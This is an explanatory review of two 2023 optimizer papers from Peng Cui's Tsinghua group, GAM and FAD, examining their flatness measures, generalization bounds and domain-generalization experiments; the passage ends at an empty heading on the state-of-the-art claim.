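# Peng Cui's group on flat minima and out-of-distribution generalization

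## The two papers and the idea of a flat minimum

In 2023 Peng Cui's research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing published two methods for training neural networks, Gradient Norm Aware Minimization (GAM) and Flatness-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization (FAD). Both are optimizers, procedures that adjust a network's parameters step by step until it fits its training data. Many different parameter settings fit the training data about equally well. Both methods rest on an older idea that settings in a wide, flat region will generalize better, meaning they will do better on new data, than settings at the bottom of a narrow pit. GAM is about new data of the same kind as the training data. FAD extends the claim to data of a different kind, such as sketches for a network trained only on photographs, paintings and cartoons.

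*Gradient Norm Aware Minimization Seeks First-Order Flatness and Improves Generalization*, by Xingxuan Zhang, Renzhe Xu, Han Yu, Hao Zou and Cui, presented GAM in June 2023 at CVPR. *Flatness-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization* presented FAD that October at ICCV, which, like CVPR, is one of the main computer vision conferences. The second paper has the same authors, except that Yancheng Dong and Pengfei Tian replaced Zou.

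### Loss, gradient and Hessian

The training loss is a number that measures how badly a network does on its training examples. For an image classifier, it is low when the network gives high probability to the correct labels. Each setting of the parameters has a loss, so we can picture a landscape where position represents the parameter setting and height represents the loss. The real landscape has millions of dimensions, one for each parameter.

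The gradient is the list of slopes at a point, one per parameter. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, and its length, called the norm, is the slope in that direction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples and takes a short step in the opposite direction. Adam, a popular alternative, also adapts the step size for each parameter. The gradient is zero at the bottom of a valley.

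But the gradient is zero at the bottom of both a ravine and a broad basin. They differ in curvature, which the Hessian records. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which shows how fast the slope along each parameter changes as each parameter moves. For ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 25 million parameters, the table would have more than 600 trillion entries. Instead of writing it out, researchers estimate its largest eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along the most sharply curved directions. Near a minimum, a move of length *t* along a direction with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by roughly ½λ*t*².

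Suppose a toy network has two parameters and a minimum where the Hessian eigenvalues are 100 and 1. Moving 0.1 along the first eigenvector raises the loss by 0.5, while the same move along the second raises it by only 0.005. The largest eigenvalue, here 100, is a common measure of sharpness because it gives the worst case. The trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, reflects the average effect of moving the parameters in a random direction. Zhang and his co-authors report both measures in each paper.

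### Why flatness might help

A flat minimum is a setting of the parameters where the training loss is low and stays low when the parameters change slightly. In 1994, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed searching for such minima. They reasoned that parameters at a flat minimum can be written down with fewer digits, because small changes barely affect the loss, and that a model with a shorter description is less likely to have memorized chance details of its training set.

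The more common argument today starts from the fact that a training set is only a sample, so the landscape it produces differs somewhat from the one that all possible data would produce. Suppose the two landscapes have the same shape but one is shifted sideways by 0.1. A network at the bottom of the training valley is then 0.1 away from the bottom of the true one. The loss on new data is 0.5 higher than in training if the curvature in that direction is 100, but only 0.005 higher if the curvature is 1. In 2017 Nitish Keskar and colleagues added some empirical support by linking the sharper minima that come from training with very large batches to worse accuracy on test data.

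The picture is suggestive, but it depends on the new landscape being a slightly shifted copy of the old one, with a shift that is small compared with the width of the valley. This is at least a reasonable hope for new data of the same kind, since the two landscapes draw closer as the training set grows. It is much less obvious for data of a different kind, because adding photographs to the training set will not make its landscape converge on the one that sketches would produce. The step from GAM to FAD therefore needs a separate argument, or at least separate evidence.

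### From SAM to the group's two methods

The group started from Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM), a method that Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current parameter setting. SAM lowers the highest loss within a fixed distance of that setting, called the perturbation radius and written ρ, so it disfavors low points where the loss rises sharply nearby. Zhang and his co-authors call the largest rise in training loss within this radius "zeroth-order flatness", because it depends on the loss itself rather than its slope. A smaller value means a flatter minimum. SAM did well in image classification, and researchers soon developed variants of it.

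In the GAM paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that the highest loss within a fixed radius can mislead in two ways. If the radius is large enough to include several valleys, a landscape with many narrow dips can reach the same maximum height as one with a few broad dips, and SAM's measure cannot distinguish them. If the radius is small and covers only part of one valley, the height at its edge may give little indication that the walls steepen just beyond it. They therefore look at slope as well as height. Their new measure, first-order flatness, is ρ times the largest gradient norm within the radius, and the GAM optimizer penalizes it. They intended GAM as an add-on to SGD, AdamW (a variant of Adam) or SAM.

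In the FAD paper, Zhang and colleagues observe that researchers who work on unfamiliar data mostly train with Adam because the standard benchmark does, and have hardly asked whether it is the right choice. Earlier studies had found that Adam tends to settle in sharper minima than SGD and to generalize less well on familiar data. So Zhang and colleagues set out to compare optimizers on unfamiliar data and to offer a better one. FAD penalizes zeroth-order and first-order flatness together, and it approximates the computationally intensive second-derivative calculations in GAM with ordinary gradients. A 2021 method called SWAD had already looked for flat minima to improve generalization on unfamiliar data, by averaging a network's parameters over many training steps.

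### Data of a different kind

Standard machine learning theory assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is accuracy on data from a different distribution than the training data. An earlier paper from the group, *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021), illustrates why accuracy falls on such data with a training set in which most of the dogs are in water. A network can lower its training loss by treating water as a sign of "dog". This correlation is spurious and doesn't hold outside the training set, so the network is likely to misclassify a dog on dry land or a cat in a pond.

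Domain generalization is a version of the OOD problem in which the training data come from several domains, such as different styles of picture, and the test data come from another domain. No examples from the test domain, even unlabelled ones, are available during training.

The usual way to measure this is DomainBed, a benchmark suite and test protocol. One of its datasets, PACS, is named for its four styles of image, or domains: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. The same seven categories of object, including dogs, guitars and houses, appear in every style. To test on sketches, an experimenter trains the network on photos, paintings and cartoons, holding back some of those images for validation (20% in the FAD experiments) to choose the learning rate and other settings. The experimenter uses the sketches only after choosing these settings. The process is repeated with each of the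 other styles left out, and the PACS score is the average of the four accuracies.

Two rules keep the comparison fair. Researchers may not use any information about the missing domain to choose settings, since a researcher who tunes on sketches is no longer testing on an unseen domain. Each method also gets only 20 random trials to search for settings, so that none wins by being tuned more than the others. Because of the first rule, researchers testing a flatness method have to choose the radius ρ and the strength of the penalty by accuracy on familiar data, and hope that these settings also work on the missing domain.

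Some missing domains are much less familiar to the network than others. The FAD experiments start from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection made up mostly of photographs, so the photo domain of PACS is hardly new to it even when left out of training. With Adam as the optimizer, the network scores 96.7% on photos and 72.7% on sketches, a difference that the average across domains doesn't show.

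FAD's authors used five more datasets, and a "domain" means something different in nearly every one:

| Dataset | Categories | What separates the domains |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 5 | Which of four existing image collections the picture comes from |
| OfficeHome | 65 | Art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs |
| Terra Incognita | 10 | Which of four locations the wild animals were at |
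| DomainNet | 345 | Six styles, from real photographs to quick drawings |
| NICO++ | 80 | The setting, such as grass, water or dim light |

DomainNet is by far the largest, with 586,575 images. The group created NICO++ itself, and on that dataset it leaves out two domains at a time instead of one.

The GAM paper doesn't test on a domain-shift benchmark. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, three standard collections of labelled images, and tested them on held-out images from the same collections. They also took pretrained networks, trained them further on smaller datasets of cars, pets or food, and tested them on more images from those datasets. In one experiment they flipped a share of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random, but this doesn't change the kind of image. The OOD claim comes from the FAD paper, and GAM is first tested on unfamiliar domains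 there, as one of the optimizers compared with FAD.

### Stable learning and trustworthy AI

Cui came to these papers from a different approach to the same problem, one his group calls stable learning. It mainly works by giving some training examples more weight than others. Suppose a training set has 100 dogs, 90 of them in water, and 100 cats, 10 of them in water. Suppose we count each dog on land and each cat in water five times, and every other animal five-ninths of a time. The weighted set then has 50 dogs in water and 50 on land, and the same for cats. Water is no longer correlated with the type of animal, so using it doesn't help a network tell dogs from cats.

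In practice, no label identifies which of the network's features represents water, so StableNet, the method in the 2021 paper, tries to make all the features independent of one another. It passes each feature through several random cosine functions and measures the covariance between the results, which detects nonlinear relationships as well as linear ones. It then looks for weights on the training examples that bring these covariances as close to zero as possible, trains the network on the reweighted examples, and recalculates the weights for the features the network has now learned. Zhang and colleagues designed it for training sets whose domains are unlabelled and unequal in size, which they considered the more realistic case.

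GAM and FAD change the optimizer without reweighting the examples. Reweighting changes the loss landscape by changing how much each error counts, while a flatness penalty changes where in the landscape training ends up. Stable learning attributes failures under a shift to reliance on spurious correlations, and it targets that reliance directly. A flatness penalty does not distinguish between a dog and the water around it, so a network that relies on the water could in principle sit in a very flat minimum. Flatness may still help, but it would have to do so for a different reason.

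Cui justifies the whole programme by arguing that a model is of little use if its accuracy holds only for data like its training data. In the 2021 paper, he and his co-authors wrote that distribution shifts make most models "fail to make trustworthy predictions". In a talk, *Towards Explainable and Stable Prediction*, he said this happens because the models that do best on a given training distribution typically exploit subtle statistical relationships, which may not hold when the environment changes. He thought the problem most pressing where people cannot retrain a model as fast as its surroundings change. In another talk, he called stability under such shifts "of paramount importance for both academic research and real applications" and proposed causal inference as the way to achieve it. He and the economist Susan Athey made the general argument in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022,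 where they tied stability to explainability and fairness. His 2024 course, *Stable Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, again started from how a model performs after deployment. In all this work, trustworthiness means that predictions stay reliable when conditions change. The two flatness papers have a still narrower focus on accuracy on test images, and do not address AI safety or alignment.

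## What the definitions and theorems prove

### The two measures

Let L(θ) be the training loss at the parameter setting θ. In the GAM paper, Zhang and colleagues define the two measures as

R₀(θ) = max [L(θ′) − L(θ)]  (zeroth-order flatness)

R₁(θ) = ρ · max ‖∇L(θ′)‖  (first-order flatness)

Both maxima are taken over every setting θ′ within the perturbation radius ρ of θ, and ‖∇L(θ′)‖ is the gradient norm at θ′. R₀ is the largest increase in loss from θ to any such θ′. R₁ is the increase that would result from moving the full distance ρ at the steepest slope found within that radius.

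R₁ is never smaller than R₀, because no route within the radius climbs faster than the steepest slope there. To prove this, let ε be the straight move from θ to the highest point in the radius. By the mean value theorem, the slope along the line at some point on it equals the average slope of the whole move, so R₀ equals the dot product of ε with the gradient at that point. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this dot product is at most the length of ε times the length of the gradient. ε is no longer than ρ, and the gradient is no longer than the longest gradient in the radius. R₁ is the product of these two upper limits, so R₀ ≤ R₁. Zhang and colleagues call first-order flatness the stronger measure because a small R₁ guarantees a small R₀, but not the reverse.

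The new measure, R₁, can differ between two minima that have the same R₀. One example is the loss A(1 − cos kx), with a single parameter x, A = 0.05 and radius ρ = 0.1. The loss has waves 0.10 high, and a larger k packs them more tightly. Doubling k from 80 to 160 narrows the valley at x = 0 and raises the number of minima within ρ of that point from three to five. The waves are no taller, so R₀ stays at 0.10. The steepest slope, Ak, rises from 4 to 8, so R₁ doubles from 0.4 to 0.8.

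Whether this helps depends on how far the landscape for new data has shifted. A sideways shift of 0.005 raises the loss by 0.004 at k = 80 and by 0.015 at k = 160, so the minimum with the lower R₁ is the better one. If the shift can be anything up to 0.1, the loss can rise by as much as 0.10 at either minimum, and R₀ measures this worst case. R₁ can also be high when the ripples do little harm. With A = 0.005 and k = 1,600, it is still 0.8, although the loss never rises by more than 0.01.

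SAM could also distinguish the two landscapes with a smaller radius. At ρ = 0.01, R₀ is 0.015 for k = 80 and 0.051 for k = 160. Zhang and colleagues reply that no fixed radius is right throughout training.

### The link to curvature

Zhang and colleagues support their measure, R₁, with a lemma that relates it to the largest Hessian eigenvalue, λ. They assume that the loss is exactly quadratic within radius ρ of a minimum. At distance ρ along the most sharply curved direction, the slope is then ρλ, so R₁ = ρ²λ. The loss at that point is ρ²λ/2 higher than at the minimum, and this difference is R₀. Under their assumption, R₁ is therefore always twice R₀, so the two measures rank any two minima identically and the lemma gives no reason to prefer either.

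This is easy to see in an appendix to the FAD paper, where Zhang and colleagues set the two equations side by side. FAD's penalty is a weighted average, αR₀ + (1 − α)R₁, with α between 0 and 1. Under the quadratic assumption it equals (1 − α/2)ρ²λ, so it again gives the same ranking.

The measures can rank minima differently only where the loss is not quadratic, and the lemma does not apply there. The table gives examples for ρ = 0.1, with the minimum at zero.

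| Loss | R₀ | R₁ | λ at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05(1 − cos 80x) | 0.10 | 0.4 | 320 |
| 0.05(1 − cos 160x) | 0.10 | 0.8 | 1,280 |
| 50x² | 0.5 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 5,000x⁴ | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |

For the first loss, the lemma's formula, λ = R₁/ρ², gives 40 when the true curvature is 320. So the GAM abstract's statement that first-order flatness bounds the largest eigenvalue is true only under the quadratic assumption. In the last two rows, which cover walls that steepen near the edge of the radius, the quartic is sharper by R₁ but flatter by λ. A quadratic also has only one minimum, but the group usually counted more than one within the radius in its own trained networks. Steepening walls and multiple minima were the group's reasons for proposing a new measure, and the lemma covers neither.

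### GAM's generalization bound

The GAM paper's main theoretical argument is an upper limit on the loss on new data of the same kind. With high probability over the choice of training set,

average loss on new data near θ ≤ L(θ) + R₁(θ) + M/√n + C

where C ≈ √[d · ln(1 + ‖θ‖²/ρ²) / 4n]

The left side is an average over random changes to the parameters, whose total length is typically about ρ. The right side starts with the training loss and the flatness measure. The term M/√n, where M is the largest possible loss on one example and n is the number of training examples, allows for the rare random changes that land outside the radius. The complexity term, C, depends on the number of parameters, d, and the parameter norm, ‖θ‖, and reflects how far training has moved the parameters from a guess made before seeing any data.

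Most of the proof comes from the original SAM paper, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). Foret, Kleiner and colleagues first bound the loss on new data by the average training loss over the random changes, plus a complexity term. They then replace that average with the highest training loss within the radius, L + R₀. Zhang and colleagues replace it with L + R₁, which loosens the bound because R₁ is larger than R₀ and the other terms are the same. In the wavy example with k = 160, R₁ adds 0.8 to the bound, while R₀ would have added 0.10.

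Even R₀ is far larger than the average it replaces. For a quadratic loss, the random changes raise the loss by about ρ²/2 times the average eigenvalue, while R₀ is ρ²/2 times the largest. A better bound of this kind would use a less demanding measure than SAM's, while GAM uses a more demanding one. Zhang and colleagues list as an open question whether a stronger flatness measure is better for generalization.

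The bound is also much too large to be informative about a real network. ResNet-18, one of the networks in the GAM experiments, has about 11.2 million parameters, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images. If we assume a parameter norm of 10 and ρ = 0.1, C is about 23, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Bringing C down to 1 would take about 26 million images. In their appendix, Foret and colleagues note that their bound exceeds 1 once ‖θ‖² is greater than ρ²(e^(4n/d) − 1). In this example, the threshold is a norm of 0.013.

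This bound holds trivially for flat and sharp networks alike, so it cannot explain why one network is a percentage point more accurate than another. Loose bounds are common in deep learning theory, and they can still suggest useful methods. A later paper, *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025), avoids the quadratic assumption and puts λ directly into the bound, but it adds a term for the loss's third derivatives and keeps a similar complexity term. With the same network and the same random changes, the new bound multiplies the third-derivative limit by about six million.

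### FAD's bound for unfamiliar data

For data from a different distribution, Zhang and colleagues take the same bound, put FAD's mixed penalty in place of R₁, and add a discrepancy term, D:

average loss on test data near θ ≤ L(θ) + αR₀(θ) + (1 − α)R₁(θ) + D + M/√n + C

D compares how much two networks' predictions disagree, on average, on the training distribution and on the test distribution. It is the largest gap between those two averages over all pairs of networks with the same architecture, whatever their parameters (strictly a supremum, since there may be no pair that reaches it).

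Because D covers every pair, it is the same whether training finds a flat solution or a sharp one. Flatness affects only the part of the bound about familiar data, so the bound is no reason to think that flatness helps with the shift itself. D equals M, the largest possible loss, if the architecture is flexible enough for two networks to agree on every photo, painting and cartoon but disagree completely on every sketch.

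Zhang and colleagues concede that they cannot optimize D without knowing the test distribution. They suggest that further assumptions about how training and test data are related might connect D to flatness. But they conclude from the bound that minimizing their penalty "leads to better generalization on test data", which doesn't follow. The bound also doesn't support mixing the two measures, because R₀ ≤ R₁ makes it tightest at α = 1, where only SAM's measure remains.

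The result assumes a covariate shift, meaning that the mix of images changes but the correct label for any given image does not. It also assumes that some setting of the network's parameters labels every image correctly. Finally, the loss must be differentiable, bounded and symmetric, and it must obey the triangle inequality, meaning that the loss between two predictions is never greater than the sum of the losses between each of them and a third.

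Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is unbounded and asymmetric, and it violates the triangle inequality. The loss between "certainly a dog" and "1% likely to be a dog" is 4.6, but the two steps through "50% likely" add up to only 0.7 + 2.3 = 3.0. The lack of symmetry and of the triangle inequality matters little. If a perfect network exists, it and the trained network are one of the pairs that D covers, so the step to test data follows directly. The lack of an upper limit matters more, because M appears in the bound.

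*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) had already proved a theorem of the same form as FAD's, although FAD states that earlier work on flatness and unfamiliar data did not "provide theoretical assurance". *SWAD*'s theorem bounds the test loss by the sum of the highest training loss within a radius, a divergence between the training and test domains, and a term for the limited number of examples. Like FAD's theorem, it assumes that the correct labels do not change between domains.

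SWAD's divergence depends only on the data, so it too is the same for flat and sharp networks. It is based on the event whose probability differs most between two domains. If no image is both a photo and a sketch, "the image is a sketch" has probability 0 in one domain and 1 in the other, and the divergence takes its largest value. The divergence term then equals 1, the largest loss that Cha and colleagues allow in their proofs, so the theorem is trivially true. D counts only differences that a pair of networks can detect, so FAD's shift term is no larger than SWAD's, but it still does not depend on flatness.

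*Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) applies SAM's bound at each step as data drift through a series of domains. The resulting bound has extra terms for the parameter norm and for how far the best parameters move between domains. Its dependence on the number of examples is also slightly worse than that of an earlier bound that did not use sharpness.

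### Convergence

The group also proves in both papers that its algorithms converge. For GAM, Zhang and colleagues show that the average squared gradient of the full objective (loss plus penalty) falls towards zero when the learning rate and ρ shrink in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far.

But ρ multiplies the penalty, so shrinking ρ removes the penalty wherever the parameters are. If ρ starts at 0.1, it is 0.001 after 10,000 steps. The proof relies on this shrinking, and its bound on the penalty's gradient holds in sharp regions as well as flat ones. The theorem therefore shows that training approaches a point where the loss has a small gradient, as ordinary SGD does under similar assumptions, but it does not show that the point is in a flat region.

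The FAD theorem uses the same schedule and has the same gap. Zhang and colleagues also leave out the division by the number of steps that would turn the sum of squares into an average. This is presumably a misprint, because a sum of squares cannot shrink as steps are added.

### The rescaling objection

An older objection applies to both measures. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, considered networks built from rectifiers, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a rectifier's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. So we can multiply one layer's weights by any positive number and divide the next layer's by the same number without changing any prediction.

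Rescaling a network's weights can change the curvature of the loss without changing the predictions. For example, consider a network with two weights that outputs w₁w₂ for the input 1 and has the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) give identical predictions on all data, but the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make this eigenvalue arbitrarily large at any minimum with a nonzero Hessian.

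Dinh and colleagues found the same problem with the highest loss in a radius. Shrinking the first layer to a total length of ρ brings the point where that layer is zero within the radius. At that point the network gives the same output for every input, so its loss is at least as high as that of the best constant guess. R₀ is then large, and so is first-order flatness, R₁, which is never smaller than R₀. A minimum can also look arbitrarily flat under weight normalization, which makes a network ignore the overall scale of its weight vectors. They expected similar behaviour from batch normalization, which standard ResNets use.

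One reply is that training does not produce such lopsided networks. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) calls the counterexamples "pathological" and cites correlations measured in practice. This is a reasonable defence of flatness as a rule of thumb, but it makes the link between flatness and generalization an empirical claim.

Other researchers changed the measure. *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network by products of weights along paths from input to output, such as w₁w₂ in the example, which rescaling does not change. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) combines a layer's curvature with the size of its weights. In the example, the curvature along w₁ is w₂², so multiplying it by w₁² gives 1 for both pairs of weights. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*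 (2023) uses an invariant measure to tighten its bounds. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) objects that several of these measures are invariant only when the rescaling is layer by layer. GAM and FAD measure distance in the ordinary way, so rescaling can change their values.

### Later theory

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) made the most direct attempt to connect flatness to the shift itself, in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*. One of them, Jiashuo Liu of Tsinghua, had earlier published with Cui. They divide the space of possible examples into cells and ask how much the loss can vary within a cell. If the test data move only within cells, the loss can increase by no more than this variation. They then prove an upper bound on the variation that is smaller for flatter minima. In their bound, unlike FAD's, flatness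 affects how much a shift can increase the loss.

The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer and random, fixed first-layer weights. It also works only for small shifts. If every sketch falls in a cell that contains no training images, the bound again exceeds the largest possible loss.

Zou and colleagues also use a different measure, the squared parameter norm times the Hessian trace. One of their examples is ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty on large parameters. They show that a heavier penalty lowers both their measure and the loss under a shift. The measure falls because the penalty shrinks the parameters. But the penalty also adds to every Hessian eigenvalue, so the same minimum would become sharper as measured by R₀ or R₁.

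The later paper *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026, first posted in November 2025) proves that flat minima can generalize badly even on data from the training distribution. The proof concerns stochastic convex problems, in which the loss on every example is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys, and the learner sees only a random sample of examples. The paper's definition of flatness is very strict. It requires the training loss to be zero throughout a ball around the minimum, so R₀ and R₁ are both zero inside that ball.

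In their construction, each example is a random string of zeros and ones. With n training examples, the string has 2ⁿ positions, and the model has one parameter for each position, plus one more. A position's parameter can add to the loss on an example only if the example has a one there. With so many positions, there is a better than even chance that at least one is zero in every training example. That position's parameter doesn't affect the training loss, but it can add to the loss on the half of new examples that have a one there.

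Setting this parameter to 1 gives a perfectly flat minimum, but the average loss on new data is about 0.2 when the flat region has radius 0.1. Another minimum, on the edge of a flat region, counts as sharp but has zero loss on new data. Schliserman and colleagues also show that gradient descent on SAM's exact objective can converge to a flat minimum that generalizes badly, and that the practical SAM algorithm can end at a sharp one.

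This is a worst case. For a training set the size of CIFAR's, with 50,000 images, the construction would need more than 2^50,000 parameters, and other flat minima in the same problem generalize well. Schliserman and colleagues do not analyse GAM or FAD, but R₁ is zero at the bad minimum, so penalizing R₁ would not push training away from it.

GAM's bound still holds in this example because its complexity term grows with the number of parameters and is very large here. But in a remark below the bound, Zhang and colleagues set that term aside and conclude that the training loss plus first-order flatness limits the loss on new data. The example contradicts this conclusion, because the training loss and first-order flatness are both zero at this minimum while the loss on new data is nonzero.

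## What the group's own experiments found

### One training step

Finding the exact steepest slope within the radius would require searching a ball with millions of dimensions at every step, so both methods approximate it. GAM starts with the gradient on a random batch of images, as SGD does, and multiplies the Hessian by this gradient scaled to length 1. The result, called a Hessian-vector product, points in the direction that increases the gradient norm fastest, and software can compute it without writing out the Hessian. GAM moves a distance ρ in that direction and computes another Hessian-vector product there to get a correction that would lower the gradient norm at that point. It then returns to its starting point and takes one step that combines the ordinary gradient with the correction, weighted by ρ and a strength setting α.

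In the toy network with Hessian eigenvalues 100 and 1, the gradient is (10, 1) at a point 0.1 from the minimum along the sharp direction and 1 along the flat one. With ρ = 0.1 and α = 1, the correction is about (10, 0.005), which doubles the step along the sharp direction and barely changes the step along the flat one.

The gradient norm penalty (GNP), which Yang Zhao, Hao Zhang and Xiuyuan Hu proposed in 2022, penalizes the gradient norm at the current parameters instead of at a nearby point. In the GAM paper, Zhang and colleagues describe it as GAM with ρ = 0. Since ρ also multiplies first-order flatness, setting it to 0 everywhere would remove the penalty, so they presumably mean that GNP stays at the current parameters but gives the penalty a nonzero weight.

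FAD avoids Hessian-vector products by comparing gradients at different points. Over a short move, the change in the gradient is roughly the Hessian times the move. Each FAD step uses four gradients, all on the same batch:

- g₀ at the current parameters, θ
- g₁ at a distance ρ from θ in the direction of g₀
- g₂ at a distance ρ from θ in the direction of g₁ − g₀
- g₃ at a further distance ρ from the point of g₂, in the direction of g₂

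The difference g₁ − g₀ approximates the gradient of zeroth-order flatness, and g₃ − g₂ that of first-order flatness. With learning rate η, penalty strength β and mixing weight α, the update is

θ ← θ − η[g₀ + β(α(g₁ − g₀) + (1 − α)(g₃ − g₂))]

By the same approximation, g₁ − g₀ is ρ times the gradient of GNP's penalty. SAM and GNP therefore penalize nearly the same thing in practice, and FAD mixes the gradient norm at θ with the gradient norm a distance ρ away. The approximation is least accurate where the loss is far from quadratic, which is also where the two flatness measures can disagree.

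An appendix to the GAM paper describes a faster version of GAM that also uses four gradients and mixes in SAM's penalty. This version has five settings to tune instead of two. The group's code repository, *GAM Optimizer*, contains only this version, so running that code doesn't test the algorithm in the paper's main text.

### GAM on familiar kinds of image

The table gives test accuracy in percent for some of the GAM experiments. The base optimizer is AdamW for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, and SGD for the ResNets.

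| Test | Base | Base + GAM | SAM | SAM + GAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.32 | 96.17 | 96.10 | 96.75 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.32 | 79.53 | 79.27 | 80.45 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.01 | 76.59 | 76.47 | 76.86 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | 71.15 | 73.58 | 73.10 | 73.70 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32, 80% label noise | 63.16 | 73.82 | 70.65 | 76.33 |

Adding GAM raises accuracy in 78 of the 80 comparisons in Zhang and colleagues' main CIFAR table, so their claim that it improves generalization for all models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is nearly true. The comparisons cover five networks, four ways of randomly altering the training images, both datasets, and either SGD or SAM as the starting point. Both exceptions are for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with RandAugment, one of the methods of altering images, where GAM lowers accuracy from 97.14 to 96.83 with SGD and from 97.58 to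 97.49 with SAM.

A harder test is whether first-order flatness is a better target than SAM's measure. In the same table, SGD with GAM beats SAM in 18 of 20 cases on CIFAR-100, by 0.4 points on average. On CIFAR-10, each method wins 10 cases, and the average difference is close to zero. GAM's lead on ImageNet ranges from 0.10 to 0.48 points. Combining GAM with SAM usually gives the best score, but PyramidNet with RandAugment reaches 86.47 on CIFAR-100 with GAM alone and 85.64 with both.

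The group also tuned GAM more than SAM, trying 78 combinations of ρ and α for GAM and six values of ρ for SAM. They tuned on a held-out 10% of the training images, not on the test set, but a wider search can still find better settings. The values they report for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ρ = 0.04 and α = 0.3, are not among those they list as searched.

The largest gain came when the group randomly changed 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels. GAM's accuracy was 10.7 points higher than SGD's and 3.2 points higher than SAM's. These figures compare each network's best accuracy during training, not its final accuracy, so they don't show how much each network later lost by memorizing wrong labels.

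GAM beat GNP in all 16 comparisons on CIFAR-100, by 0.27 to 2.00 points and 0.9 on average. This is the paper's best evidence that looking a distance ρ away helps. However, Zhang and colleagues took GNP's settings and search procedure from the original GNP paper, so the two methods were not tuned in the same way.

### Counting minima within the radius

The group's argument for first-order flatness depends partly on the loss having several minima within ρ. To check this, Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with SAM and chose 100 random directions for each. They moved along each direction in steps of 0.01, up to ρ = 0.1, and recorded the training loss after each step. They counted the local maxima and minima together, and concluded that most directions had more than one minimum.

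The readings may be mostly noise. For a SAM-trained ResNet-18, the group reports a Hessian trace of 542, spread over about 11.2 million parameters. Over a move of 0.1 in a random direction, curvature should therefore raise the loss by only about 0.0000002 on average, small enough for rounding errors to matter. The plotted counts run from two to eight, and a sequence of ten random numbers has 5.3 peaks and dips on average. Even a real dip along one line need not be a minimum, because the loss may fall in other directions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that trained networks have several minima within the radius.

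### FAD on unfamiliar domains

In the FAD paper, Zhang and colleagues compare nine optimizers on six datasets, using the pretrained ResNet-50 and the 20 trials that DomainBed allows. SAM, GAM and FAD all build on SGD in this comparison. The table shows five of the optimizers, and the other four average 65.7 (YOGI), 66.0 (AdamW), 66.2 (AdaBelief) and 66.3 (AdaHessian).

| Dataset | Adam | SGD | SAM | GAM | FAD |
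|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.2 | 79.9 | 85.3 | 86.1 | 88.2 |
| VLCS | 77.3 | 78.1 | 78.2 | 78.5 | 78.9 |
| OfficeHome | 67.6 | 68.5 | 68.0 | 68.2 | 69.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 44.4 | 44.9 | 45.7 | 45.2 | 45.7 |
| DomainNet | 43.0 | 43.2 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 44.4 |
| NICO++ | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| Average | 65.6 | 65.3 | 66.4 | 66.6 | 67.6 |

FAD has the highest average accuracy across the six datasets, but its lead over SAM ranges from zero on Terra Incognita to 2.9 points on PACS, and is between 0.7 and 1.2 points on the other four. Almost half of the PACS gain comes from sketches, where accuracy rises from 77.4% to 82.8%. That is encouraging because sketches are the PACS domain least like ImageNet, but the six-dataset average makes the improvement look more general than it is. FAD also ties with SAM on Terra Incognita and with AdaHessian on DomainNet, so the paper is wrong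 to claim that it beats every rival on every benchmark.

GAM is only 0.2 points ahead of SAM on average, and 0.1 without PACS. The reported uncertainty on PACS is 0.6 points for GAM and 1.0 for SAM, so there is little evidence that first-order flatness alone is better than zeroth-order flatness for unfamiliar domains. The larger gain comes from FAD, which combines the two kinds of flatness. FAD had three extra settings to tune in the same 20 trials.

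The finding about Adam is more modest but easier to accept. Adam's reported score is the lowest, or tied for lowest, on every dataset except PACS. (The low score on NICO++ seems to be an arithmetic error, because Adam's scores on the six domains average 77.4, which is above SGD's score.) AdamW does better than Adam on five datasets, and no optimizer is best on every dataset. Adam is therefore a questionable default, although the best of the ordinary optimizers, AdaHessian, is only 0.7 points ahead of it on average.

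The comparison may have put SGD at a disadvantage to Adam, because the paper gives one range of learning rates, from 0.00001 to about 0.0003, and SGD often needs larger values. SGD's PACS score rises from 79.9 after 5,000 steps to 81.4 after 10,000 and 82.6 after 15,000, as we would expect if each step were too small. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier study found SGD better than Adam after hundreds of trials. Flatness penalties can make the steps larger, as in the toy example, so part of the gain over SGD could be unrelated to flatness.

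### The state-of-the-art claim

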